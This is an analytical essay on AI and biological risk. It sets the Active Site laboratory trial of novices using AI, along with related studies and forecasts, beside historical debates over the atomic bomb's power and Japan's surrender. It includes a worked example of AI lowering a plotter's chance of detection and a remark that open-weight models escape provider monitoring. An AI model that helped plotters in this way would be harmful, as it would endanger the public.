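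Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) compared the new model with the company's own Claude Fable 5 and found it no more capable overall. A company can reasonably use that comparison to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards than the last one, but not to show that either model adds little to what the internet already provides. A new model can also be better at biology without being more capable overall.

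In the same month, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence on biology to support a numerical risk threshold, although they made an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks. One gap in the evidence is how far help with desk work carries over to laboratory work. Models did not significantly help novices in the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

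### Human helpers and the chance of getting caught

All of these trials compare people who have a model with people who have the internet. A real plotter might instead ask someone for help, and that person could inform the police, attract their attention or turn out to be an undercover officer. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a report from the research organization GovAI, distinguishes two ways AI could make such plots more dangerous. It could give plotters better technical help than they would otherwise get, or make them harder to detect, partly by reducing their need to contact other people.

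Suppose a plotter working alone has a 10 percent chance of making a working weapon and an 80 percent chance of avoiding the police. A skilled helper raises the first chance to 30 percent but cuts the second to 30 percent, because there are now messages to intercept and another person who might talk. An AI model gives exactly the same technical help without the exposure:

- Alone: 0.10 × 0.80 = 8 percent
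- With a human helper: 0.30 × 0.30 = 9 percent
- With an AI model: 0.30 × 0.80 = 24 percent

A test of technical skill would show no difference between the model and the helper, but the plot is more than two and a half times as likely to succeed with the model. An average score, a threshold or the best plan would not show this effect, because they measure only the quality of the work.

The GovAI researchers reviewed past cases and found that police had foiled a large share of bomb plots. Some plotters had learned from other terrorists online, who gave them tailored advice and helped them fix mistakes, much as a chatbot can. It is harder to say how well this applies to biology, because Mouton and colleagues counted only 36 biological attacks among more than 209,000 terrorist attacks in 50 years, too few to show how often a helper gives a biological plot away.

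Using an AI model can also expose a plotter. Anthropic monitors its services for misuse, including dangerous uses of biology. If the company running the model noticed and reported half of the plotters in the example, the chance of success with AI would fall from 24 to 12 percent, not far above the chance with a human helper. A plotter who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home avoids that risk.

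## Early predictions that the atomic bomb was just another bomb

RAND tested the chatbots of summer 2023, and much better ones had replaced them within two years. People who judged the atomic bomb in the late 1940s also had only early evidence. They could study just a handful of explosions, two of them over cities, yet some drew conclusions about New York, the Soviet Union and the next war. Two well-known sceptics, Alexander de Seversky and the British physicist Patrick Blackett, each got something important right. De Seversky visited both ruined cities in 1945, and Blackett published a book on the subject in 1948.

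### What de Seversky saw

De Seversky was a Russian-born fighter pilot and aircraft designer whose book *Victory Through Air Power* had sold more than half a million copies. He toured Japan as a consultant to the Secretary of War, and Time reported his verdict from Tokyo that the atomic bomb was just another bomb. He said 200 B-29s with ordinary bombs could have done the same, and that in an American city of steel and concrete, such as New York, the atomic bomb would have done no more damage than a ten-ton TNT bomb.

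The first claim was sound, and close to the Survey's later estimate of 220 planes. De Seversky was also right about much of what he saw. He told an army newspaper that Hiroshima's houses had been made of old, rotten wood with heavy tile roofs, and that concrete buildings were still standing, though gutted by fire (Graham (1945), in *De Seversky Claims Power Of Bombs Overemphasized*).

The staff of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey saw the same concrete shells and also measured the damage. Between 2,000 and 3,000 feet from the point beneath the Nagasaki explosion, the bomb destroyed or structurally damaged only 9.5 percent of the floor area of reinforced concrete buildings. Between 4,000 and 5,000 feet, where the blast was weaker, the figure was 56 percent. The bomb had happened to explode over some of the strongest buildings in the city, most of them designed to resist earthquakes,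 while the concrete buildings farther out were mainly single-story factories with thin arched roofs. A visitor to the center therefore saw unusually strong buildings, whereas most American buildings were not designed to resist earthquakes.

The height of the explosions was also misleading. A 100-pound bomb bursting on the ground produces a higher pressure within about 18 feet than the atomic bomb produced anywhere in either city. The atomic bomb did its damage through pressure that lasted longer and reached much farther. The Survey's engineers thought that a lower explosion at Hiroshima would have wrecked the center more thoroughly without doing much less damage farther out, so the buildings were still upright partly because of the altitude chosen.

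The phrase "just another bomb" leaves out two of de Seversky's qualifications. He accepted that an ordinary raid that did the same damage would have killed fewer people, and he said he was speaking of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, not future ones.

### A ten-ton bomb on New York

President Truman had given the opposite impression when he announced the attack on Hiroshima. In the statement reprinted in *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, he said the bomb had more than 2,000 times the blast power of the British Grand Slam. The Grand Slam weighed about ten tons, so Truman was making nearly the same comparison as de Seversky, who put the ratio at 1.

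The Survey's figures give an answer between them. A ten-ton bomb could be expected to damage the structure of brick buildings out to 400 feet, compared with 6,000 for the Nagasaki bomb. The atomic bomb's radius was 15 times as large, so its area was 225 times as large. Truman's ratio was too high because it compared explosive power, not damage. De Seversky's was too low for brick, and it fails even for concrete:

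| Buildings structurally damaged | Square miles | Multiple of the ten-ton bomb's area |
|---|---|---|
| Brick, by a ten-ton bomb | 0.018 | 1 |
| Reinforced concrete, Hiroshima | 0.05 | 3 |
| Reinforced concrete, Nagasaki | 0.43 | 24 |
| Multistory brick, Hiroshima | 3.6 | 200 |
| Brick, Nagasaki | 4.1 | 225 |

The two rows for concrete buildings favor de Seversky's claim as much as possible, because they compare the atomic bomb's effect on strong buildings with the ten-ton bomb's effect on weaker ones.

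New York was not a concrete city in any case. In a census table that the United States Strategic Bombing Survey reprinted, 51 percent of its structures were brick and 40 percent were wood. Only 2 percent were in the group that included blast-resistant buildings. (The census went by exterior material, so it may have counted a steel tower faced with brick as a brick building. Central Manhattan would have stood up better than these percentages suggest.)

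TNT also gives off no nuclear radiation. The radiation from the atomic bombs was lethal out to about 3,000 feet on average, which is an area of one square mile. Manhattan held 145,000 people per square mile during the day, and concrete would have shielded many of them, but not all. British investigators allowed for stronger houses than Japan's and still expected one bomb to kill 50,000 people in a British city.

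### Blackett's arithmetic

Blackett made a more careful case in his book, titled *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* in Britain and *Fear, War, and the Bomb* in the United States. He had been a naval officer in the First World War and had pioneered the use of scientific methods in military planning in the Second. He won the Nobel Prize in physics in 1948.

Soon after Hiroshima, Time had calculated that 123 atomic bombs would carry as much destructive power as all 2.45 million tons of bombs the Allies had dropped on Europe. That treats each atomic bomb as 20,000 tons of ordinary bombs. Blackett compared damage instead and counted one atomic bomb as 2,000 tons, according to a review by the physicist William Fowler (Fowler (1949), in *P.M.S. Blackett*). His figure is much better, and close to the Survey's 2,100 tons for Hiroshima. He then reasoned as follows:

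1. The Allies dropped 1.3 million tons of bombs on Germany "without decisive result". German war production kept rising until the summer of 1944, and Blackett thought Germany lost mainly because of its losses on land, especially on the Eastern Front.
2. At 2,000 tons each, 650 atomic bombs would have done the same damage. Blackett allowed for better bombs and lowered the number to about 400, which makes each one worth 3,250 tons.
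3. A country with more land and people takes more bombs to defeat. A decisive result against the Soviet Union would therefore take thousands.

In the second step, Blackett made a modest but defensible allowance for better bombs. By the cube-root rule, a bomb with twice the energy destroys about 1.6 times the area, which would raise the 2,000-ton figure to about 3,200 tons. His improved bomb was therefore roughly twice as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Time reported that an American general, Harold Bull, had hinted at such a bomb in a talk to 250 mayors.

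Blackett thought atomic bombs could do harm and be useful, but that they would not settle a war. The socialist writer Joseph Hansen (1949) quotes his prediction that a war begun with them would continue as a "long-drawn-out and bitter struggle over much of Europe and Asia".

### Torrey's reply

Volta Torrey, the managing editor of *Popular Science*, had helped write the Survey's reports and thought Blackett had misused them. In his April 1949 *Letter on Blackett's Book*, Torrey contrasted Blackett's figure of thousands of bombs with an estimate of 50 by William Laurence of the *New York Times*. Laurence had allotted one bomb to each of the 40 Soviet cities with more than 200,000 people, and added ten for the larger cities and the Caucasus oil fields.

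Torrey first disputed Blackett's reading of the German evidence. The Survey also reported that production had held up for surprisingly long, but it still concluded that air power was decisive, partly because it made the invasion of France possible. Until May 1944, the Allies did not attack the plants that made nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel. The German air force used 195,000 tons of fuel that month and only 41,000 tons in November. On the Eastern Front, the Germans massed 1,200 tanks at the Baranov bridgehead and lost them because they ran out of fuel. Bombing had therefore helped win even the land battles that Blackett considered decisive, though Torrey conceded that Blackett could call this an indirect effect.

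The choice of targets is a bigger problem for Blackett. Ten plants made 80 percent of Germany's aviation fuel, and one group of factories at Schweinfurt made 52 percent of its bearings. If one atomic bomb could have wrecked each fuel plant, ten bombs would have cut off most of the aviation fuel, compared with the 400 in Blackett's calculation. The 1.3 million tons included bombs that missed and bombs dropped on targets that mattered little. Torrey wrote that Blackett should have looked for the tonnage that would have been enough. The tonnage that failed doesn't show how much that was, because the Allies spread it over several years and many kinds of target.

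Torrey also rejected using a country's size to estimate how many bombs an attacker would need, noting that an elephant is many times bigger than a mouse but has only one heart. Attacking the Soviet Union might take five or ten times as many bombs as attacking Germany if the Soviet economy were really five or ten independent economies, but Torrey said Blackett had given no evidence that it was.

Other critics had questioned whether the effects of years of bombing could predict the effects of the same destruction in a few days. Torrey mentioned this objection, and Lord Cherwell, who had been Churchill's scientific adviser, had made it in December 1948 (*The Atomic Bomb in War*). The objection is strong because Germany had time between raids to repair and move factories.

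Torrey's last point was that attackers, unlike particles in a laboratory, change their behavior as they learn. An air force that has discovered the importance of fuel plants will probably not leave them alone for years again. However, defenders learn too. The Survey's staff also knew which German plants mattered because they could inspect them after the war, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. Torrey admitted that the German figures might not apply there.

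Part of the disagreement was over the word "decisive", which the reviewer in The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948) said caused much of the confusion. Perhaps no weapon can conquer an equal opponent by itself, but the atomic bomb could well tip the balance between two equal opponents. The reviewer doubted that the Allies would have risked landing in Normandy if they had known that Germany had even two or three atomic bombs, because all the supplies had to come ashore in one small area. Two bombs might therefore stop an invasion, even though hundreds would not make a continent surrender.

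### The Harmon Report

American officers were working on the same problem in secret. In May 1949 a committee of six from the Air Force, Army and Navy, led by Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, assessed the opening attack in the current war plan (Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*). The Air Force intended to hit 70 target areas in about 30 days, with what historians usually give as 133 atomic bombs. The committee expected the following results:

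- Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40 percent, but not permanently.
- As many as 2.7 million people would die and 4 million more would be casualties, out of 28 million in the target cities.
- The oil industry would suffer severe damage, and aviation fuel would soon run short.
- The Soviet Union would not surrender, and most of its people would become more willing to fight.

At first, Soviet armies could still advance rapidly into Western Europe and the Middle East. Shortages would weaken them later, but the committee could not say when, because it didn't know how much fuel they had stored.

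This supports Blackett's main conclusion better than anything he could have cited in public. The support is stronger because the committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target area, and left the chances of that to a separate study. Norstad's staff had expected only 48 percent of bombs to be effective. The committee's estimates of deaths were also far below some public predictions. Hansen wrote that American militarists were predicting 40 million deaths in the first few days, about 15 times the committee's highest figure.

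But the committee called the advantages of using atomic bombs early "transcending" and wanted the country to be ready to deliver as many as possible. In July the Joint Chiefs of Staff added comments to the report by Harmon and colleagues, and these comments support two of the objections to Blackett. The Chiefs expected the oil industry to lose appreciably more than 30 to 40 percent of its capacity and thought the speed of the destruction would delay repairs.

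Physicists also disagreed with each other. Philip Morrison had written a frightening account of a single atomic bomb on New York, but in *Blackett's Analysis of the Issues* (February 1949) he agreed that even a thousand bombs would not decide a major war by themselves. He explained that the atomic scientists had been writing about homes and people, while Blackett was writing about strategy. A month later, Scientific American's *A U. S. Physicist's Reply to Professor Blackett* (1949) argued that a sudden air attack on military targets would be decisive in any future war. The Harmon committee's findings count against that claim, at least for the force the United States had in 1949, and against Laurence's claim about 50 bombs if "decisive" means surrender.

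### More bombs and bigger bombs

The public could only guess how many bombs existed. Time's *Background for War* gave estimates of the American stockpile that ran from several hundred to "a small four figures". The American government has since released the numbers:

| End of year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |
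| 1951 | 438 |
| 1952 | 841 |
| 1953 | 1,169 |
| 1954 | 1,703 |
| 1955 | 2,422 |
| 1960 | 18,638 |

When Blackett's book came out, the United States had about 50 atomic bombs, and he equated 400 with the whole bombing of Germany. The American stockpile passed 400 in 1951 and 2,000 in 1955. Within seven years of the book, the country had met the requirement of thousands of bombs that had seemed like a reason to doubt the weapon.

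The bombs also became much more powerful. Hydrogen bombs get much of their energy by fusing light atoms instead of only splitting heavy ones. The United States tested a hydrogen device equivalent to about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons) in November 1952, and one of 15 megatons in March 1954. According to the preface to *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the first version of the handbook, in 1950, described bombs equivalent to thousands of tons of TNT, and by 1957 its publishers needed a new version to cover bombs equivalent to millions of tons.

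Blackett's method can be used to estimate how much the increase in bomb yield mattered. A 10-megaton bomb has 500 times the energy of a 20,000-ton bomb, so by the cube-root rule its blast destroys about 63 times the area. If the smaller bomb does as much damage as 2,000 tons of ordinary bombs, the larger one does as much as about 126,000 tons. About ten of the larger bombs would match the 1.3 million tons dropped on Germany, compared with the 400 improved atomic bombs in Blackett's estimate. Ten is too low because few targets are big enough for all of that blast to count, but the calculation also ignores fire and radioactive fallout.

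According to RAND's *Implications of Nuclear Weapons in Total War* (1957), the Second World War had provided enough experience of bombing to write a proper theory of air strategy, but the atomic bomb then made much of that experience out of date. Blackett had chosen Germany as his evidence because it was a larger sample than two Japanese cities, but it was a sample of conventional bombing.

Blackett changed his argument as the weapons changed. By 1956, when both sides were armed, he thought a global war was very unlikely because each side feared the other's retaliation. A reviewer in The Spectator (1956) thought that events had restored his reputation. But those events gave little support to his earlier calculations, because mutual deterrence depends on bombs being terrible enough to frighten both sides.

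### Which errors they could have avoided

De Seversky could have avoided the mistake about New York. Anyone could inspect the damaged brick buildings more than a mile from the center, and the 1940 census recorded what American buildings were made of. The Survey's staff used both within months. De Seversky was more careful when he limited his claim to the first two bombs, but he doesn't seem to have revised his view as the stockpile grew. According to his publisher, his *Air Power* (1950) still treated the bomb as a new weapon that required no new strategy, because aircraft had to deliver it like any other bomb.

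Blackett could have avoided two errors by using sources he already had. The Survey's reports contained the evidence about fuel plants, and nothing in them justified scaling the number of bombs to a country's size. It is harder to blame him for missing the hydrogen bomb, because although scientists had discussed the idea since the war, nobody found a practical design until 1951. A hostile review from 1949 accused him of ignoring "many crucial technical and political possibilities" (*The Bomb and Blackett*). This criticism is fair at least about the number of bombs, since the factories existed, each further bomb was cheap, and Brodie had already based his 1946 argument on the future stockpile.

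The first examples of a weapon can show what it does now, and later models will probably do at least as much. They do not show how powerful later models will become or how many weapons will be built. Blackett could still have used the first atomic bombs as evidence if he had stated the conditions under which his conclusion held. On his own figures, atomic bombing alone would not defeat the Soviet Union while the United States had fewer than about 2,000 bombs and none much more than twice as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. A reader in 1952 could then have seen that the limit on power had been passed, and a reader in 1955 that the limit on numbers had also been passed.

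## A laboratory trial in which AI did not significantly help novices

Blackett's estimate went out of date within about seven years, as the United States built more and bigger bombs. Evidence about AI can go out of date much faster. The largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners do biology took place in the summer of 2025 and found no significant effect. By the time the results came out in February 2026, companies had released newer models.

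### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI do much better on written biology questions, but that doesn't show whether they can do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their nonprofit, Active Site, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About 80 percent were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Active Site randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters.

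Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants also completed a warm-up task and a measurement task. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours before random assignment, in how to use AI. They had to find their own methods and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. However, all the materials were supplied and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous process, so the trial tested separate skills and not a whole project.

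Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial, recording their main outcome before it began so that they could not later choose whichever result looked best. They also blinded it, so the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. They lowered the standard for one core task after the trial ended, but before they knew who was in which group.

### Four people against five

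The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 percent; p = 0.759). These results show no sign of uplift, but they depend on very few people. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead.

The trial was also unlikely to detect even a large relative effect. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial with groups of this size and the test that Hong and colleagues used would have a statistical power of about 29 percent, so it would miss the effect about seven times in ten. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to reach significance, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. Hong and colleagues give a power of 36 percent for a doubling of the odds, probably calculated with a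 more approximate method, and they acknowledge that the trial was too small.

The researchers had expected the tasks to be easier. Their pilot work suggested that about 19 percent of people would succeed with the internet and 40 percent with AI, and 75 people per group gave a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, the trial would have needed about 380 people per group.

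The trial measured how many novices succeed more precisely than how much AI helps them. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 13 percent. That is good evidence that most beginners with the AI of mid-2025 could not finish these tasks in eight weeks. The evidence that AI made no difference is weak, because the confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, meaning AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

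### Single tasks and intermediate steps

More people succeeded at the individual tasks, so those results are less sensitive to one or two lucky participants:

| Task | Succeeded with AI (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 63 | 59 | 1.05 |
| Growing human cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 |
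| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 1.58 |
| **All three core tasks** | **4** | **5** | **0.79** |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but five coin tosses would give at least four heads nearly one time in five. None of the differences was significant, though the one for growing cells came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. That p-value fell to 0.025 when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who had attended nearly every session. But they tested four tasks this way, and a Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

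The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner, typically in three attempts instead of four. This fits the idea that AI saves beginners time on a task many of them can eventually learn without it.

Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so an early lead carries through to later steps. The researchers estimated an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. These results support the claim that AI helped beginners get started and make progress, but they don't show whether the same people would have finished with more time.

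Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none. A doubling is still possible, but a fivefold benefit is very unlikely.

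The upper limit of about 2.6 applies to one typical task, and small gains can multiply over a chain of tasks. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. For the three core tasks together, the model's estimate is lower, at 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Both estimates depend on the assumption that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to be evidence about the others.

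### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for success at all three core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
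| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

All three forecasts for the AI group lie above the range of 2 to 13 percent that fits the data, so the trial counts against them. But the virologists' largest error was expecting beginners to be far better at laboratory work than they were. They were more accurate about the effect of AI, since their two forecasts imply that it would raise the success rate by only a third, which is close to the pooled estimate.

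The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change seems right because the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

More surprisingly, they expected that if the trial were repeated, 7 percent of the AI group would succeed with 2026 models and 11 percent with 2030 models. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6 and 7.5 percent, a spread of about one participant in a group of 77. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasters had all seen the same result and each other's earlier answers.

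### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

Many people attribute the result to beginners' lack of tacit knowledge, and the trial offers some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful technique looks like. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) similarly suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

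But some of the failures happened before the physical work began. In November 2026, researchers at the nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes the DNA task, in which people first had to choose materials and a method. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

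The success rate for the physical work was therefore 12 in 29, or 41 percent, instead of 12 in 56, or 21 percent. If all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12, compared with 14 in the internet group. That estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed the right answer may also have been better in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed later anyway. Still, it suggests that correct advice could have made a large difference.

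This matters because AI companies can fix bad advice more easily than novices' lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled badly worded questions much better. Their study examined old conversations and newer models' answers but had no new participants, so it hasn't shown that novices would now succeed more often.

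The way people used the models also limited how much the models could help. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded a picture, though a photograph is an obvious way to show what has gone wrong with an experiment. Heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

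In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on people's inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher, but far fewer people managed the other two core tasks.

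### Ten people at Los Alamos

According to Hong and colleagues, the few earlier public studies of hands-on laboratory work were very small, short or both. In one of them, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, a routine three-day task. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

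On the first attempt, three of the five novices in the AI group completed the task, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers then tested the samples and found the protein in three from the AI group and two from the internet group, so the AI group's threefold advantage on the first attempt nearly disappeared. Even the first gap is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favor about 26 percent of the time. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike.

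The study is more useful for its observations. An earlier version of the AI, which could see and talk, kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The later version avoided this, but some of its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. As in the larger trial, the AI seemed to improve people's speed more than their chance of getting a result.

### Novices and experts

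Some biosecurity writers think the trial studied the wrong people. Experts can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so they should benefit from an improved model before novices do. By the time a trial shows that AI helps beginners, people with some training may have benefited for years. Past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and a senior American biodefense researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

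The case for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt a biological attack. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology PhDs. Raising the novices' chance of success by 0.07 percentage points would then add about as many successful attacks as raising the experts' chance from zero to certainty. This calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to attack, which is doubtful, and it ignores that an expert's attack might do far more damage. But if the numbers are even roughly right, an uplift far too small for any practical trial to detect could still matter.

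This calculation weakens both the reassurance from the Active Site trial and the case for studying only experts. It also leaves out people with a little training, who outnumber experts and may gain more from AI than complete beginners do. Many of the trial's participants were close to that group, since half came from biological fields.

No laboratory trial of AI with experts seems to have been published. Hall's Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. This suggests that experts face some of the same limits as novices, though the report is not an experiment. Experts differ so much in ability that small groups of them would be hard to compare in a trial. A crossover trial would reduce this problem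 by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, with half using AI first.

Novices might also avoid doing the laboratory work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that someone could design an experiment with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The large gains in desk-based studies would then matter more than the small ones in the laboratory. Nobody had properly tested this approach when the commentary appeared, and how dangerous it is would depend partly on whether the staff recognized what they were making.

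### How soon a trial goes out of date

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has published lessons from the Active Site trial, written by one of the researchers who helped run it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of laboratory work alone. Participants with AI received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so the trial provides little evidence about either model.

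Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money, according to METR, because some sets of biology test questions cost as much as a trial. A trial with 380 people per group would cost about $9.4 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, but it would probably cost less because most of the costs are fixed. Saving time is harder than saving money, because companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

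METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Between trials, a company could release a model, then strengthen its safeguards if the next trial revealed a problem. METR accepts that this works only if the company can still change the safeguards after release and a few months of higher risk would be tolerable. It also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop.

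The internet group's 6.6 percent should stay useful for years as a baseline for what beginners can do without AI. The AI group's 5.2 percent will go out of date sooner, because it depends on the models of mid-2025 and people's skill in using them, and both have changed. A finding of large uplift would have stayed true for longer than a finding of little uplift, because later models will probably help at least as much as earlier ones.

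No trial of similar size with 2026 models seems to have been published. Until there is one, researchers can use the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues identified to judge more cheaply whether the old result still holds. If wrong advice caused many of the failures in 2025 and current models give the right advice, the 2025 result is no longer good evidence that AI adds little. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly suggest using a few large trials to find where AI helps or misleads people, then turning those moments into tests to run on every new model.

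AI agents can already be tested on some laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, tests how well they interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. But a test without human participants can't show whether a beginner would think to ask the AI for help, understand its answer or follow it correctly.

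## Whether Japan would have surrendered without the atomic bombs

Active Site's laboratory trial had a comparison group, but there is no such comparison for the end of the war with Japan, so any estimate of what the atomic bombs changed depends on reasoning about what would have happened without them. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* of July 1946 gives the staff's opinion that Japan would "certainly" have surrendered by 31 December 1945, and "in all probability" by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet Union's entry into the war or any plan for an invasion.

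This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if events had been different. The staff imagined three things being different at once, so their claim is much stronger than the one people usually take from it, that the bombs were unnecessary. They were claiming that ordinary bombing, the naval blockade and Japan's earlier defeats would have been enough to bring about the surrender.

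### The same page of the report

Just before giving this opinion, the staff wrote that there was "little point" in attributing the surrender to any one cause. The two statements are consistent, because several causes can contribute to a result that would have happened without some of them. But people who can't say how much each cause contributed have little basis for saying which ones were unnecessary, let alone when Japan would have surrendered without them.

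The Survey staff's account of the last days of the war is harder to reconcile with the opinion. A council of six men decided Japan's war policy. After the Allies demanded surrender in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July, three were prepared to accept and three wanted to fight on unless they got better terms. The staff found that this disagreement persisted "exactly as before" even after the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and the Soviet Union entered the war on 9 August. Prime Minister Suzuki then used the fear of more atomic attacks to bring the Emperor into the discussion, and the Emperor chose surrender.

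The atomic bomb helped to break the deadlock, and the staff did not explain what else would have broken it by 1 November, or why more conventional bombing would have persuaded three men whom neither Hiroshima nor the Soviet attack had moved. They could have pointed to the Emperor, who told the council on 20 June that Japan needed a plan to end the war at once, but the council still had not agreed on terms when Hiroshima was bombed almost seven weeks later.

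### Paul Nitze's forecast

Paul Nitze, a vice chairman of the Survey, wrote much of the *Summary Report*. According to *The Levers of Influence*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he had already written a plan for the air war against Japan over the Fourth of July weekend of 1945. His work on Germany had convinced him that attacks on transport could cripple a war economy, and he expected Japan to surrender by March 1946. He also thought an invasion would be a catastrophe.

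The Survey's representatives had told American commanders in June that blockade and bombing could force Japan to surrender without an invasion. The commanders reasonably decided that nobody could predict the political effects of bombing well enough to rely on them.

Nitze arrived in Japan in September, and the main work of collecting evidence began in October. He told his staff to finish their interviews and fieldwork by 1 December so that they could be home for Christmas. Two months was a short time to work out how a secretive government had decided to surrender, especially through interpreters and after Japanese officials had destroyed many of their records.

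*The Levers of Influence* says that Nitze had reached his conclusion before he landed and that he pressed the Japanese leaders for the answers he wanted. He was pleased when Marquis Kido, the Emperor's closest adviser, told him that the loss of the island of Saipan in 1944 had led Kido to seek peace. Kido had an obvious reason to present himself as a moderate to officials of an occupying army.

Between July 1945 and July 1946, Nitze changed his estimate of the latest date for Japan's surrender from March 1946 to the end of 1945. Good evidence from Japan might have justified that change, but most of the witnesses gave evidence against it.

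### What the Japanese leaders told the Survey

In articles published in 1995, Robert Newman and Barton Bernstein each re-examined the interrogations and found that they did not support the Survey's opinion that Japan would have surrendered early without the atomic bombs. The testimony of Prince Konoye, a former prime minister, is the hardest to reconcile with that opinion. He had wanted peace, and the Emperor had chosen him to go to Moscow to seek it. Yet when the Survey's interrogators asked him in November 1945 how long the war would have lasted without the atomic bomb, he said it would probably have gone on all that year.

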